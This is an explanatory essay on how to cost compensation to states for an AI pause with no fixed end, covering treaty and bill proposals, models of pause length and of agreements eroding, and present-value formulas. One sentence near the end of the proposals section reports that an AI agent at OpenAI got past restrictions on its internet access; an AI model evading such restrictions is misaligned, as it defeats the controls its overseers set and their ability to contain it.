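# Costing compensation for an AI pause with no fixed end date

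## Conditional AI pauses and what current proposals say about their length

A conditional pause on artificial intelligence (AI) is a halt on developing more capable AI systems that ends when stated conditions are met, rather than on a set date. Researchers, campaigners and members of the US Congress have proposed several such pauses, mostly because they fear that companies will build systems that nobody can control. A halt would cost some states a good deal of money, and other states might offer to compensate them in order to win their consent. The parties may agree on an amount per year, but the total would also depend on how long the pause lasts, which depends on how fast safety research progresses and who decides that it has gone far enough.

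The plans aim at frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these systems by having software repeatedly adjust billions of internal numbers until the system performs well. The arithmetic this takes is called training compute and is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They would rather limit what systems can do, but they use training compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it, whereas inspectors can count chips and hours in advance.

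### How a pause can end

A proposal for a pause can state how long it should last. In March 2023, more than a thousand technologists and business leaders asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A state that wanted to compensate another for such a pause could have started by estimating six months of losses, though the request set no maximum length.

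Instead of a fixed end date, a pause can have exit criteria, which are conditions that someone must judge to be met before the pause ends. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, have called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far more able than people) until there is "broad scientific consensus" on its safety and "strong public buy-in". These conditions set no number of years, and they leave open who would declare that a consensus exists. This call appears in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a 2026 bill that also contains a conditional halt.

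Some pauses combine conditions with set dates. A sunset clause makes a restriction lapse on a set date unless the parties renew it. A periodic review requires them to meet at intervals and decide whether to continue. In practice, the two differ when the parties cannot agree, because a sunset clause then ends the restriction, while a review clause usually leaves it in place. A state that has promised to pay for as long as the restriction lasts must then pay for another few years if a review ends in deadlock.

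Compensation payments need not cover the same period as the pause. In the simplest arrangement, the funder, a state that pays into a compensation fund, supports each recipient every year until the pause ends. This makes the funder's liability open-ended. But a fund could also close after five years while the pause lasts twelve, leaving the recipient to bear the last seven years of losses alone. Payments might also continue after the pause, because a country whose chip engineers have emigrated and whose data centres have aged does not recover its income the day the ban lifts. Or the funder might settle the whole claim at the start with a single payment, called a buyout. The recipient then bears the risk of a long pause and gains if the pause collapses within a year. Under all of these arrangements, a long pause costs someone money, and the contract determines which party bears that cost.

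Owners of AI chips and data centres would have a claim to compensation if the rules left their equipment idle or confined it to less profitable work. Their governments would lose tax and national income, as would the countries that make the equipment. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced logic chips for AI, and that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Everybody else would forgo benefits that better AI might have brought. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and a government that shared this belief could claim very large compensation for the delay. Most of these losses would recur each year of a pause.

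### A treaty of unlimited duration

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Their draft agreement of November 2025 has fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires inspectors' approval for smaller runs above 10²² FLOP. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility under inspection. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them.

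Research into better training methods would stop as well. Algorithmic progress has been cutting the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a permitted training run would achieve what took about 240 times as much compute at the start, so a limit on compute alone would do little to hold back AI abilities.

The draft agreement is "of unlimited duration". The same terms appear in Article XV of the version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the essay accompanying the draft, Scher and colleagues write of postponing superintelligence for "potentially decades".

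The articles themselves contain no test for ending the ban. Suggested conditions appear only in the essay, where the authors leave the details open to debate:

- a strong field of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, with a years-long record of solving its problems;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work;
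- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a globally monitored project that develops further AI with due caution.

Governments might add conditions about unemployment, the concentration of power or international stability. The demand for a years-long record matters most for estimating the cost of compensation because it sets a minimum length for the pause. Even if a researcher solved the central problem in the first month, the field would need years to show that the solution held up. None of the listed conditions limits how long the pause could last.

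An Executive Council would decide when to end the ban. It acts by consensus and its first members are the United States and China, so either government could keep the ban in force by withholding its agreement. If one of them also received compensation, it could prolong its own payments this way. The ban might also loosen gradually, since a technical body under the Council can change the compute limits and grant exceptions (for medical technology or self-driving vehicles, for example) unless a Council member objects. A contract that pays "until the pause ends" would need to define how much loosening counts as an end.

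Every three years after the agreement enters into force, the Council would convene a conference to review how the agreement is working. The precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, whose members meet for review every five years. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter interval because AI changes quickly, and they think it may need to be shorter still. The agreement would not need to be renewed at these conferences, so the ban would stay in place even if a conference agreed on nothing.

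A state must give twelve months' notice to withdraw, and may do so only if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it would still face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

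Under these terms, a funder that wanted to stop paying could not leave the agreement without serious consequences, so its promise is firmer than a twelve-month notice period would suggest. If the money stopped, a recipient could hardly threaten to resume development, because it would lose the hardware if it left. This assumes that the payments are part of the agreement. If they were pledged separately, funders could stop paying and remain members in good standing, while recipients stayed bound.

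### Why prepare for decades, and for what

MIRI argues for a long halt partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and experts disagree widely. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk compared with the present race, but they say it might also not be enough. They therefore prefer an agreement that can last, which governments could end early if they decided a shorter halt was acceptable. They add that governments would need years to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power even if alignment turned out to be easy.

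Scher and colleagues grant that AI systems might shorten the wait by doing the alignment research themselves. But they worry that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would bring more of the danger the research is meant to remove. They also doubt that people could trust the early systems, or get useful work out of untrustworthy ones. If they are right, it would be risky to plan on a short pause.

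This is a reasonable argument about risk, but it treats preparing for a pause of decades, and stopping early if possible, as nearly free. Compensation would add a cost, because funders would have to pledge money for the long case as well as the short one, and recipients would want to know that the pledge would still be good in year twenty.

Critics complain that MIRI's plan lacks an exit. This is unfair to the authors' intentions, since an appendix sketches a staged path that ends with safely building superintelligence. But the complaint is mostly right about the treaty text, because the path has no dates and no article obliges anyone to apply a test. Scher and colleagues also describe a less orderly ending, in which governments come to fear that a secret project will succeed despite the agreement and start to consider abandoning the agreement.

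In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group that earlier wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published a rival plan. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a detailed scenario, offered as a recommendation rather than a forecast, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Ten years is much more manageable for a funder than "potentially decades", but a real agreement along these lines could run shorter or longer. One reader, commenting under the announcement, understood the group to expect that the treaty would eventually collapse, and to want a slowdown only so far as it lets alignment research outpace AI research in general. On that reading, a pause may end because the treaty collapses before anyone has declared the work finished.

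In the same discussion, the estimated length of a pause varied with its purpose. The scenario sketches a longer halt, Plan S, which one participant described as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. The scenario's authors call it a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. Another participant favoured a variant that heavily restricts the supply of computing hardware, and guessed that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years. A third wanted to use the halt to raise human intelligence before anyone returned to the problem. One of the scenario's authors replied that doing so across the whole population was almost impossible in less than about 30 years. A state that agreed to pay until that condition was met would therefore be committing to about 30 years or more. These are offhand figures from a comment thread and are not a sound basis for a budget, but they range from 15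 years to 30 or more even among people who broadly agree about the danger.

### Halts that wait for a legislature or a regulator

The data centre moratorium bill of 2026, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States, with the end of the halt tied to future law. Existing centres could keep running, and the bill does not prohibit training itself. It covers sites that develop or operate AI models at scale, as well as any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts and either the dense power supply or the liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

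The moratorium would last until Congress had passed one or more laws containing certain safeguards. These include safety measures, above all a federal review of AI products before their release. The laws must also prevent job losses from AI and share the companies' wealth with the American public. New data centres must not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, they must create union jobs, and the communities around them must have the power to refuse them. Finally, the U.S. Senate text requires a provision in those laws that "expressly terminates the moratorium under this subsection". Without that provision, the moratorium would continue even if Congress enacted every safeguard.

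The bill has no sunset clause and no review date. The Secretary of Energy would report to Congress every quarter on each data centre's finances, energy use and employment, but no report would trigger a decision. Anyone forecasting the length of this halt would have to forecast coalitions in Congress on labour, energy and tax, and progress in AI safety might have little effect on how long it lasts.

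On 23 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced another bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had established safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The permanent ban would be easier to price because its stated length is fixed, while the length of the pause depends on how fast an agency that does not yet exist can write its rules. Cappelletti judged that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

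The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes making the start of a pause conditional too. Its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, set out in a 2025 paper, would establish a compute threshold above which developers face strict oversight. Auditors would examine their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced systems, would supervise the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The same institutes would presumably let development resume once they judged the risks acceptable, but the Observatory's summary gives no maximum length for a pause and no timetable for review.

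A fund attached to this treaty might never pay anything, or it might have to start paying at short notice and continue for years. The treaty's design does, however, allow for a numerical test. As an example of a risk threshold, the Observatory cites American nuclear regulation, which set a goal of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. There is no agreed way to calculate such a number for AI. If someone found one, funders could at least track the number and revise their estimates of how long they would be paying.

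### The slowdown proposals of autumn 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies have also called for restraint, though of a milder kind. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies must slow improvements to their models so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that progress would "still seem fast". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, spent the day promoting the counterargument that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up, and dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government.

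Amodei accepts part of that objection. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China, before Chinese projects pull ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A slowdown among American companies therefore has a rough time limit, whatever its organisers intend. An agreement that included China would remove that limit, and states might demand payment for such an agreement. The pauses most likely to need compensation are therefore those whose length is least predictable.

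In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed up with principles for legislation and a list of voluntary steps by Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles as risk assessment; testing and auditing; outside evaluators with the same access as employees; a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems in a self-reinforcing cycle); and pacing the frontier itself.

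Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on 30 November. They want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to loosen these limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. This amounts to a series of small conditional pauses, each with its own exit test and no set date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, the body that would check compliance or the penalty for breaking the rules. The scheme as it stands could not support a compensation agreement, because its restrictions have no clear start or end date.

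The companies have tried short pauses themselves. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by six weeks, for reasons other than a safety incident. OpenAI suspended the training and testing of its most capable models in September after several incidents, including one in which an AI agent got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI itself bore what it calls "a real competitive cost". At the start of December 2026, all the longer and wider halts were still proposals.

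### No sum and no schedule for states

None of these proposals, as published or announced, gives a sum or a schedule for compensating states. The MIRI draft comes nearest to a fund. Members of the Executive Council would pay assessed contributions, which are compulsory shares on a scale the Council sets, but the money would finance the coalition's regular budget, not its members' losses. The Council adopts that budget by consensus, so if it financed compensation the same way, payments would depend on Washington and Beijing agreeing on each budget for as long as the ban lasted.

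Scher and colleagues mention payments to private parties. They suggest that the United States might bring chips into monitored facilities under the Takings Clause of its constitution, which allows the government to seize private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. That money would go to American owners. Whether a temporary restriction counts as a taking is a separate legal question. For researchers who lose their work, they point to the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful employment. Reluctant states, by contrast, would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would face economic sanctions if those inducements failed.

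One advantage of benefits in kind over cash is that they can run for exactly as long as the restriction without anyone having to forecast its length. However, their value to the recipient may vary. Access to a monitored data centre that runs existing models may be worth a lot in the first year, but rather less to a government that had hoped to sell the chips for the next generation.

The data centre moratorium bill has no compensation clause either, for American builders or for foreign states. It would add to losses abroad by prohibiting exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. The Existential Risk Observatory does treat incentives as one of the five processes that an agreement on AI safety needs to settle. A commenter on its announcement explained that incentives would be hard to get right because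 dominant countries resist giving up an advantage or bearing what they regard as a disproportionate cost, as the struggle to get large economies to accept meaningful carbon measures has shown.

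## How long a safety-conditioned pause might last

The length of a conditional pause depends on how much safety research the exit criteria require and how fast researchers can do it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), uses these two quantities to calculate a minimum length under stated assumptions, which is not a forecast. Its central assumptions come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation by the AI Futures Project, which says it is "highly uncertain" about the numbers and offers them only as an example.

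### The minimum time for safety research

Gan models the period of development from when AI can do all software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, by which Gan means that people irreversibly lose control of AI.

The catastrophe hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. It is a rate, so it can exceed one. At a hazard of 2.82 a month, the catastrophe would arrive after about eleven days on average. Safety knowledge is the stock of methods for aligning, inspecting and testing AI systems, and it lowers the hazard of every later system by the same proportion. The productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured, is the amount of protection that a month of work adds.

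Gan bases a working value for research productivity on the AI Futures Project's guess that outside assessors, backed by a legal cap on each company's risk, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would have the same effect and solves for the productivity that would make this true. At that productivity, a month of research at the usual effort (5 percent of a laboratory's compute) removes 8.3 percent of the hazard of all later systems. Gan calls this value the fitted productivity and sets it to 1.

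Suppose a regulator caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three leading companies. The minimum time can then be calculated in four steps.

1. Without any safety knowledge, the last and most capable system would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Researchers must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times, since 2 to the power of 5.8 is roughly 57.
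3. With all compute on safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months. That is twenty times the usual share of compute, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so knowledge grows only 2.74 times as fast.
4. The halvings together take at least 17.2 months. (Multiplying the rounded figures gives slightly less.)

The time in months, T, satisfies T ≥ ln(2.82/0.0492) / (0.236 × a) ≈ 17.2/a, where a is productivity relative to the fitted value. The minimum rises as productivity falls, to about 30 months at 0.57 of the fitted value and about 69 months, or almost six years, at one quarter. Gan does not give the last figure, but it follows from the same formula.

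Halving the permitted hazard adds only 2.9 months to the minimum pause at the fitted productivity, so the strictness of the ceiling matters less than one might expect. This is reassuring because Gan's ceiling is lax. A laboratory that never broke it could still face up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe over 30 months, although the plans Gan simulates carry far less risk. By the same formula, a ceiling a hundred times lower would raise the minimum pause from 17 months to about 37. If productivity were also a quarter of the fitted value, the minimum would be about twelve years. A funder estimating the length of a pause should probably worry more about how well safety research works than about how strict the criteria are.

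How much of this time development would be halted depends on how negotiators word the exit criteria. If researchers must know enough to protect the last system before anyone resumes development, the halt lasts at least 17.2 months. Gan also examines a plan in which a laboratory halts development to do only safety research, then resumes its original path while that research continues. Under the same assumptions, at the fitted productivity, the version of this plan that costs customers least needs a halt of only 7.5 months. The shorter halt is enough because compute keeps growing during it, so the laboratory can then repeat its original progress with 21 percent of its compute instead of 50 and give 40 percent to safety.

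### A promise about risk or a promise about dates

A government that promises to keep risk below the ceiling may also want to promise an end date, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan therefore allows a delay of 12 months on top of the normal 18, for a total of 30 months. If productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value, safety research alone takes longer than 30 months, and no rule can meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline.

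The regulator then has to choose between holding hazard to the ceiling and fixing the shares of compute that laboratories devote to development and safety. If a controller holds hazard to the ceiling and the danger of the systems is unchanged, Gan finds a delay of 12 months at the fitted productivity, 33 months at half of it and 76 months at a quarter. With fixed shares, development would finish 12 months late whatever the productivity, but the remaining risk would vary. In a version that holds the full-speed risk at 75 percent, fixed shares leave about a 16 percent chance of catastrophe at the fitted productivity and about 60 percent at a quarter of it.

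A pause with exit criteria lasts until risk has been reduced enough to meet them, so disappointing research increases the compensation bill. A fixed end date makes the bill more predictable, but disappointing research then leaves everyone in more danger when the pause ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in drafting treaties. Finke rates a fixed time limit high for ease of verification but low for accuracy in tracking risk, and rates progress in safety research and social preparedness high for accuracy but medium for verification.

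A funder could limit the bill under a promise about risk if it had evidence that productivity exceeded some minimum. Gan shows that without such a minimum, nobody can guarantee both a strict ceiling and any finite deadline.

### Whether AI could shorten the wait

Some people expect AI to do much of the safety research. According to Gan, Amodei argues that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago, and that slowing down could give researchers another year or two to do it. In Gan's formula, doubling the fitted productivity would cut the minimum pause to less than nine months.

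A pause also halts progress on the AI systems that would do the safety research. Gan tests a case where this research becomes three times as productive as AI advances from the first milestone to the last. If a laboratory had the final productivity from the first day, Gan's figures imply a minimum of only about six and a half months, but it would have to build the advanced systems first. A laboratory that halts at the first milestone for a year, then resumes as in Gan's plan, still needs 0.64 of the fitted productivity to keep both promises, compared with 0.69 if research never improves.

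Automation is a better argument for a late pause than for a short one. The AI Futures Project thinks time is much more valuable late in the process, when smarter AIs can help with alignment. Plan A therefore halts development only at the level of top human experts, but the halt still lasts five years. Waiting also adds risk, because the systems in use become more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause reduces risk most if it starts immediately, unless old safety knowledge also loses value as AI changes. If half of that knowledge loses its value and research productivity triples, the best time to start is the ninth month, which lowers risk by about three percentage points more than starting immediately.

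### Time to agree that the criteria are met

Gan assumes that assessors can measure the hazard and tell when it falls below the ceiling. But governments would need time to agree on a test and then to believe the result. The years-long record of success that Scher and colleagues ask for could by itself take longer than Gan's 17.2 months.

Finke describes how to judge progress as an open problem. The arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveys offer little help, because none sets out criteria for ending it entirely. Finke would give a new organisation five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits on AI. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The five years would cover only writing the conditions, and meeting them could take longer. Funders would therefore have a clearer time limit if the parties failed to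 agree, because the agreement would end after five or seven years, whereas adopting demanding conditions could keep it running longer.

A system can also pass a safety test before it is safe. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A fund that stopped paying when the system passed the first test would have stopped too early.

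Inspectors also need tools. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States and China use their AI dialogue to prepare verification measures, so a good deal of this work is still to be done. The AI Futures Project warns that without preparation each country might temporarily have to shut down most of its AI chips. A hurried pause could therefore cost the most in its first months, but waiting for better tools would delay its start.

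### Why an agreement weakens as it continues

Even if safety research needs five years, rival governments may not keep their agreement for that long. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and both pay for monitoring that may uncover a secret programme. If the leader discovers the follower's programme before being overtaken, it restarts its own and the race resumes, but it may discover the programme too late.

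The time available for a response is the time the follower needs to catch up with a halted leader, which is 12 months at the start of the pause. This is longer than the six-month lag because the follower has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes, and Gan attributes about four fifths of the follower's early progress to that learning.

Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so that compute doubles every six months. The visible gap stays the same because neither country's best system improves. But a secret programme that starts a year into the pause has four times as much compute as one that starts at the beginning, and catches up in 8.6 months. One that starts after two years needs only 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the faster monitoring has to uncover cheating to be of any use, and faster monitoring costs more.

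To estimate when the pause would break down, Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 from cooperation, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds. A cheater discovered in time gets the race payoff of 1.0, so complying is worthwhile if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32 percent. As the response time shrinks, keeping that chance at 32 percent takes more monitoring, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At Gan's assumed monitoring cost, the required spending reaches 1.5 when the response time has fallen to 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

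| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has equal compute but is still six months behind | Never |

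Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, the game stops applying after 31.8 months because a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart, not because the pause collapses. "Supportable" means only that neither country would gain by cheating if the other complied. Both may still race if each expects the other to cheat.

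Every date in the table falls well before month 60, when a five-year pause would end. Scheduling a longer pause does not solve the problem. In a variant with slower AI development, Gan doubles the planned pause to 72 months, and cooperation is supportable only until month 19.1, or month 27.8 with equal safety research. On these numbers, members of a five-year fund could lose their incentive to cooperate in the second or third year, unless monitoring became much cheaper or several of the improvements happened together.

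The dates deserve little confidence. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, and the example treats being overtaken even temporarily as decisive. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks, including an 80 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, cooperation can be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused even if a rival cheated, so its threat to restart is not credible. The two papers also share an author, a model of AI progress and several inputs from the AI Futures Project, so neither independently confirms the other.

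The direction of the effect is more credible than its timing, because the direction depends only on research capacity growing while the visible frontier stands still. Governments could stop that growth by freezing the stock of chips, and in Gan's equations the response time would then stop shrinking. The freeze would make the agreement last, but chipmakers and the countries that host them would lose more sales, which would add to the compensation bill.

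### Whether a payment could extend cooperation

Gan's model contains no payments between countries, but one is easy to add. Suppose the leader pays the follower 0.2 for complying, about an eighth of what each country gains by avoiding a race. Cooperation is then worth 2.7 to the follower and 2.3 to the leader. The follower has less reason to cheat, although the leader will spend less on monitoring. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the response time the countries need falls from 6.9 to about 5.4 months, and cooperation lasts until about month 26 instead of month 18.9. Equal safety research extends cooperation by about as much.

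The leader cannot go on buying time in this way. Once the payment exceeds about 0.24, the leader gains so little from the pause that its own temptation to cheat becomes the obstacle, and its money cannot extend cooperation beyond about month 28. Other countries could pay without weakening the leader's incentives. If they gave the follower 0.7, the whole difference between a successful secret advance and cooperation, it would have no reason to cheat at any date. (This keeps Gan's assumption that the follower always has 12 months to answer cheating by the leader.)

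All these results depend on the follower being paid only after inspectors confirm its compliance. If a follower that cheats secretly can keep collecting until it is caught, the payment also rewards cheating, and a payment of 0.2 from the leader would end cooperation about a month sooner. The calculations extend a game with invented payoffs, so they cannot be used to estimate how many dollars would buy an extra year. They do suggest that a payment can prolong a pause if the follower loses it by cheating.

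Some governments might pause without being paid. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a different game, in which two countries weigh the advantage of building superintelligence first against the cost of losing control of it. If both think that cost is high enough, each pauses out of self-interest. In an intermediate case, the leading country pauses but the trailing country races, because it sees a chance to overtake at a risk it can accept. Compensation would be most useful in that case, paid to the trailing country.

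In this model the countries choose only once, so their agreement does not weaken over time. But their choice depends on how dangerous they believe AI is, and that belief could change during a long pause. After several years without a serious incident, a government might decide that the danger had been exaggerated and ask for more money to stay in the pause.

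## The cost of a yearly payment with no end date

A funder that promises to pay until a pause ends cannot know the total cost in advance, but it can calculate an average cost across the pause's possible lengths. Suppose a recipient loses $10 billion a year, an illustrative figure, and a fund promises to replace the whole loss until the pause ends.

### A constant chance of ending

A payment due later costs less than the same payment due today, because the funder can invest the money in the meantime. The present value of a stream of payments is the sum that would cover all of them if the funder invested it now. For a payment of $10 billion a year during a pause that never ended, that sum would be about $333 billion if investments earned 3 percent a year, because the interest alone would cover each payment. The formula for this present value is C/r, where C is the yearly payment and r is the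 interest rate (the discount rate).

Compensation costs less for a pause that may end than for a permanent one. How much less depends on the ending rate λ, the chance per year that a pause still in force ends. In the simplest model, λ is constant. The pause then lasts 1/λ years on average, so a rate of 0.2 means an average of five years. The chance that it lasts longer than t years is e^(−λt).

The expected cost follows from comparing one day with the next. Let V be the expected present value of all remaining payments while the pause is in force. Over a short period of h years, say a day, the funder pays Ch. There is a chance λh that the pause ends in that time, and then nothing more is due. Otherwise the funder faces the same prospect as the day before, so the remaining cost is V again, less a fraction rh because it now lies a day further off. Therefore

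V = Ch + (1 − λh − rh)V,

which rearranges to V = C/(r + λ). (The equation leaves out the product of λh and rh, which is negligible over a day.)

The ending rate works like extra interest. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* applies the same rule to lenders, who should charge interest that reflects the borrower's yearly chance of default. With an ending rate λ of 0.2 and r at 3 percent, the expected cost of the pause is $10 billion/0.23, or $43.5 billion.

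Half of pauses with this ending rate would be over within three and a half years and cost less than $35 billion in undiscounted payments. But one in twenty would outlast 15 years, by which time the funder would have paid $150 billion. The funder couldn't rely on the average as an insurer with hundreds of unrelated claims could, because a worldwide AI pause is a single claim, with no short claims to offset a long one. If a fund set aside $43.5 billion and invested it at 3 percent, the money would run out after about four years and eight months, when there would be a 39 percent chance that the pause was still in force.

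A constant ending rate also allows a pause to end in its first week, which is unrealistic if safety research has to come first. If the pause could not end before Gan's minimum of 17.2 months and had an ending rate of 0.2 after that, the expected cost would be $55.7 billion.

### When nobody knows the ending rate

The five-year average is a guess. Suppose instead that the funders consider two cases equally likely. In the fast case, the pause lasts 2 years on average, so its ending rate is 0.5 and the expected cost is 10/0.53, or $18.9 billion. In the slow case, it lasts 20 years on average, so the rate is 0.05 and the expected cost is 10/0.08, or $125 billion. The average of the two costs is $71.9 billion.

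Averaging the ending rates first understates the expected cost. The average rate of 0.275 would give $32.8 billion, less than half the right figure, because the slow case contributes little to the average rate but most of the cost. The slow case also makes the result more sensitive to the discount rate. The expected cost is $93 billion at 1 percent and $59 billion at 5 percent.

Suppose the pause is still in force after five years. By Bayes's rule, the funders should multiply the initial probability of each case by the chance that a pause of that kind would last five years, then divide each result by the sum of the two. Out of 1,000 such pauses, 500 would be fast and 500 slow. After five years, 41 of the fast ones and 389 of the slow ones would still be running, so about 90 percent of the 430 remaining pauses would be slow.

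The expected remaining time is therefore about 18 years (90 percent of 20 plus 10 percent of 2), and the expected remaining cost is about $115 billion, both higher than on the first day.

| Years the pause has lasted | Chance of the slow case | Expected years remaining | Expected remaining cost, valued at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.0 | $71.9 billion |
| 1 | 61% | 13.0 | $83.7 billion |
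| 2 | 71% | 14.8 | $94.3 billion |
| 5 | 90% | 18.3 | $114.9 billion |
| 10 | 99% | 19.8 | $123.8 billion |

After five years, the funders have learned that the pause is probably a slow one, because most fast ones would have ended by then. The pause itself has not changed, since a slow pause that reaches its sixth year is just as likely to end that year as it was in its first.

A fund that set aside the full $71.9 billion at the start would have about $30 billion left after five years but would need $115 billion. The funders would have to find another $85 billion, on top of the $50 billion already paid out. There is a 43 percent chance of reaching this point.

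The result also holds with more than two cases. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) gives a formula, due to Sozou, for a rate that could be anything above zero, with low rates the most likely. If the average rate is k, the chance that a pause lasts longer than t years is 1/(1 + kt). With k at 0.2, a quarter of pauses outlast 15 years, compared with one in twenty when the rate is known to be 0.2. The average length is infinite because the chance of a longer pause falls too slowly as t grows. Discounting keeps the expected cost finite, at about $85 billion.

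The estimated ending rate also falls as the pause goes on, from 0.2 at the start to 0.1 after five years. The true rate is constant, but the best estimate of it falls with each year the pause continues. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the same pattern for a broader family of starting beliefs.

This reasoning can be taken too far, as in Gott's rule, which predicts how long something will last from its age alone. Under that rule, a pause that had lasted five years would have an even chance of lasting another five. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises the rule for ignoring known time scales. For example, a person of 80 does not have an even chance of reaching 160, because death rates rise steeply with age.

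The ending rate of a pause could also rise with age. Safety research accumulates, and if researchers needed a known amount of it, each year of work would bring the end nearer. The agreement might also weaken, as it does in Gan's model of cheating, and the payments would then end sooner because the pause had failed. Funders should therefore consider how the research is progressing as well as how long the pause has lasted. But while nobody can measure how productive the research is, a pause that has overrun its forecast is evidence that the work is slow, and funders should usually lengthen the forecast.

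### Losses that shrink

The yearly loss may fall below $10 billion over time. If it falls at a rate d, the funder's expected remaining cost shrinks by a fraction dh each day, and the expected cost becomes C/(r + λ + d).

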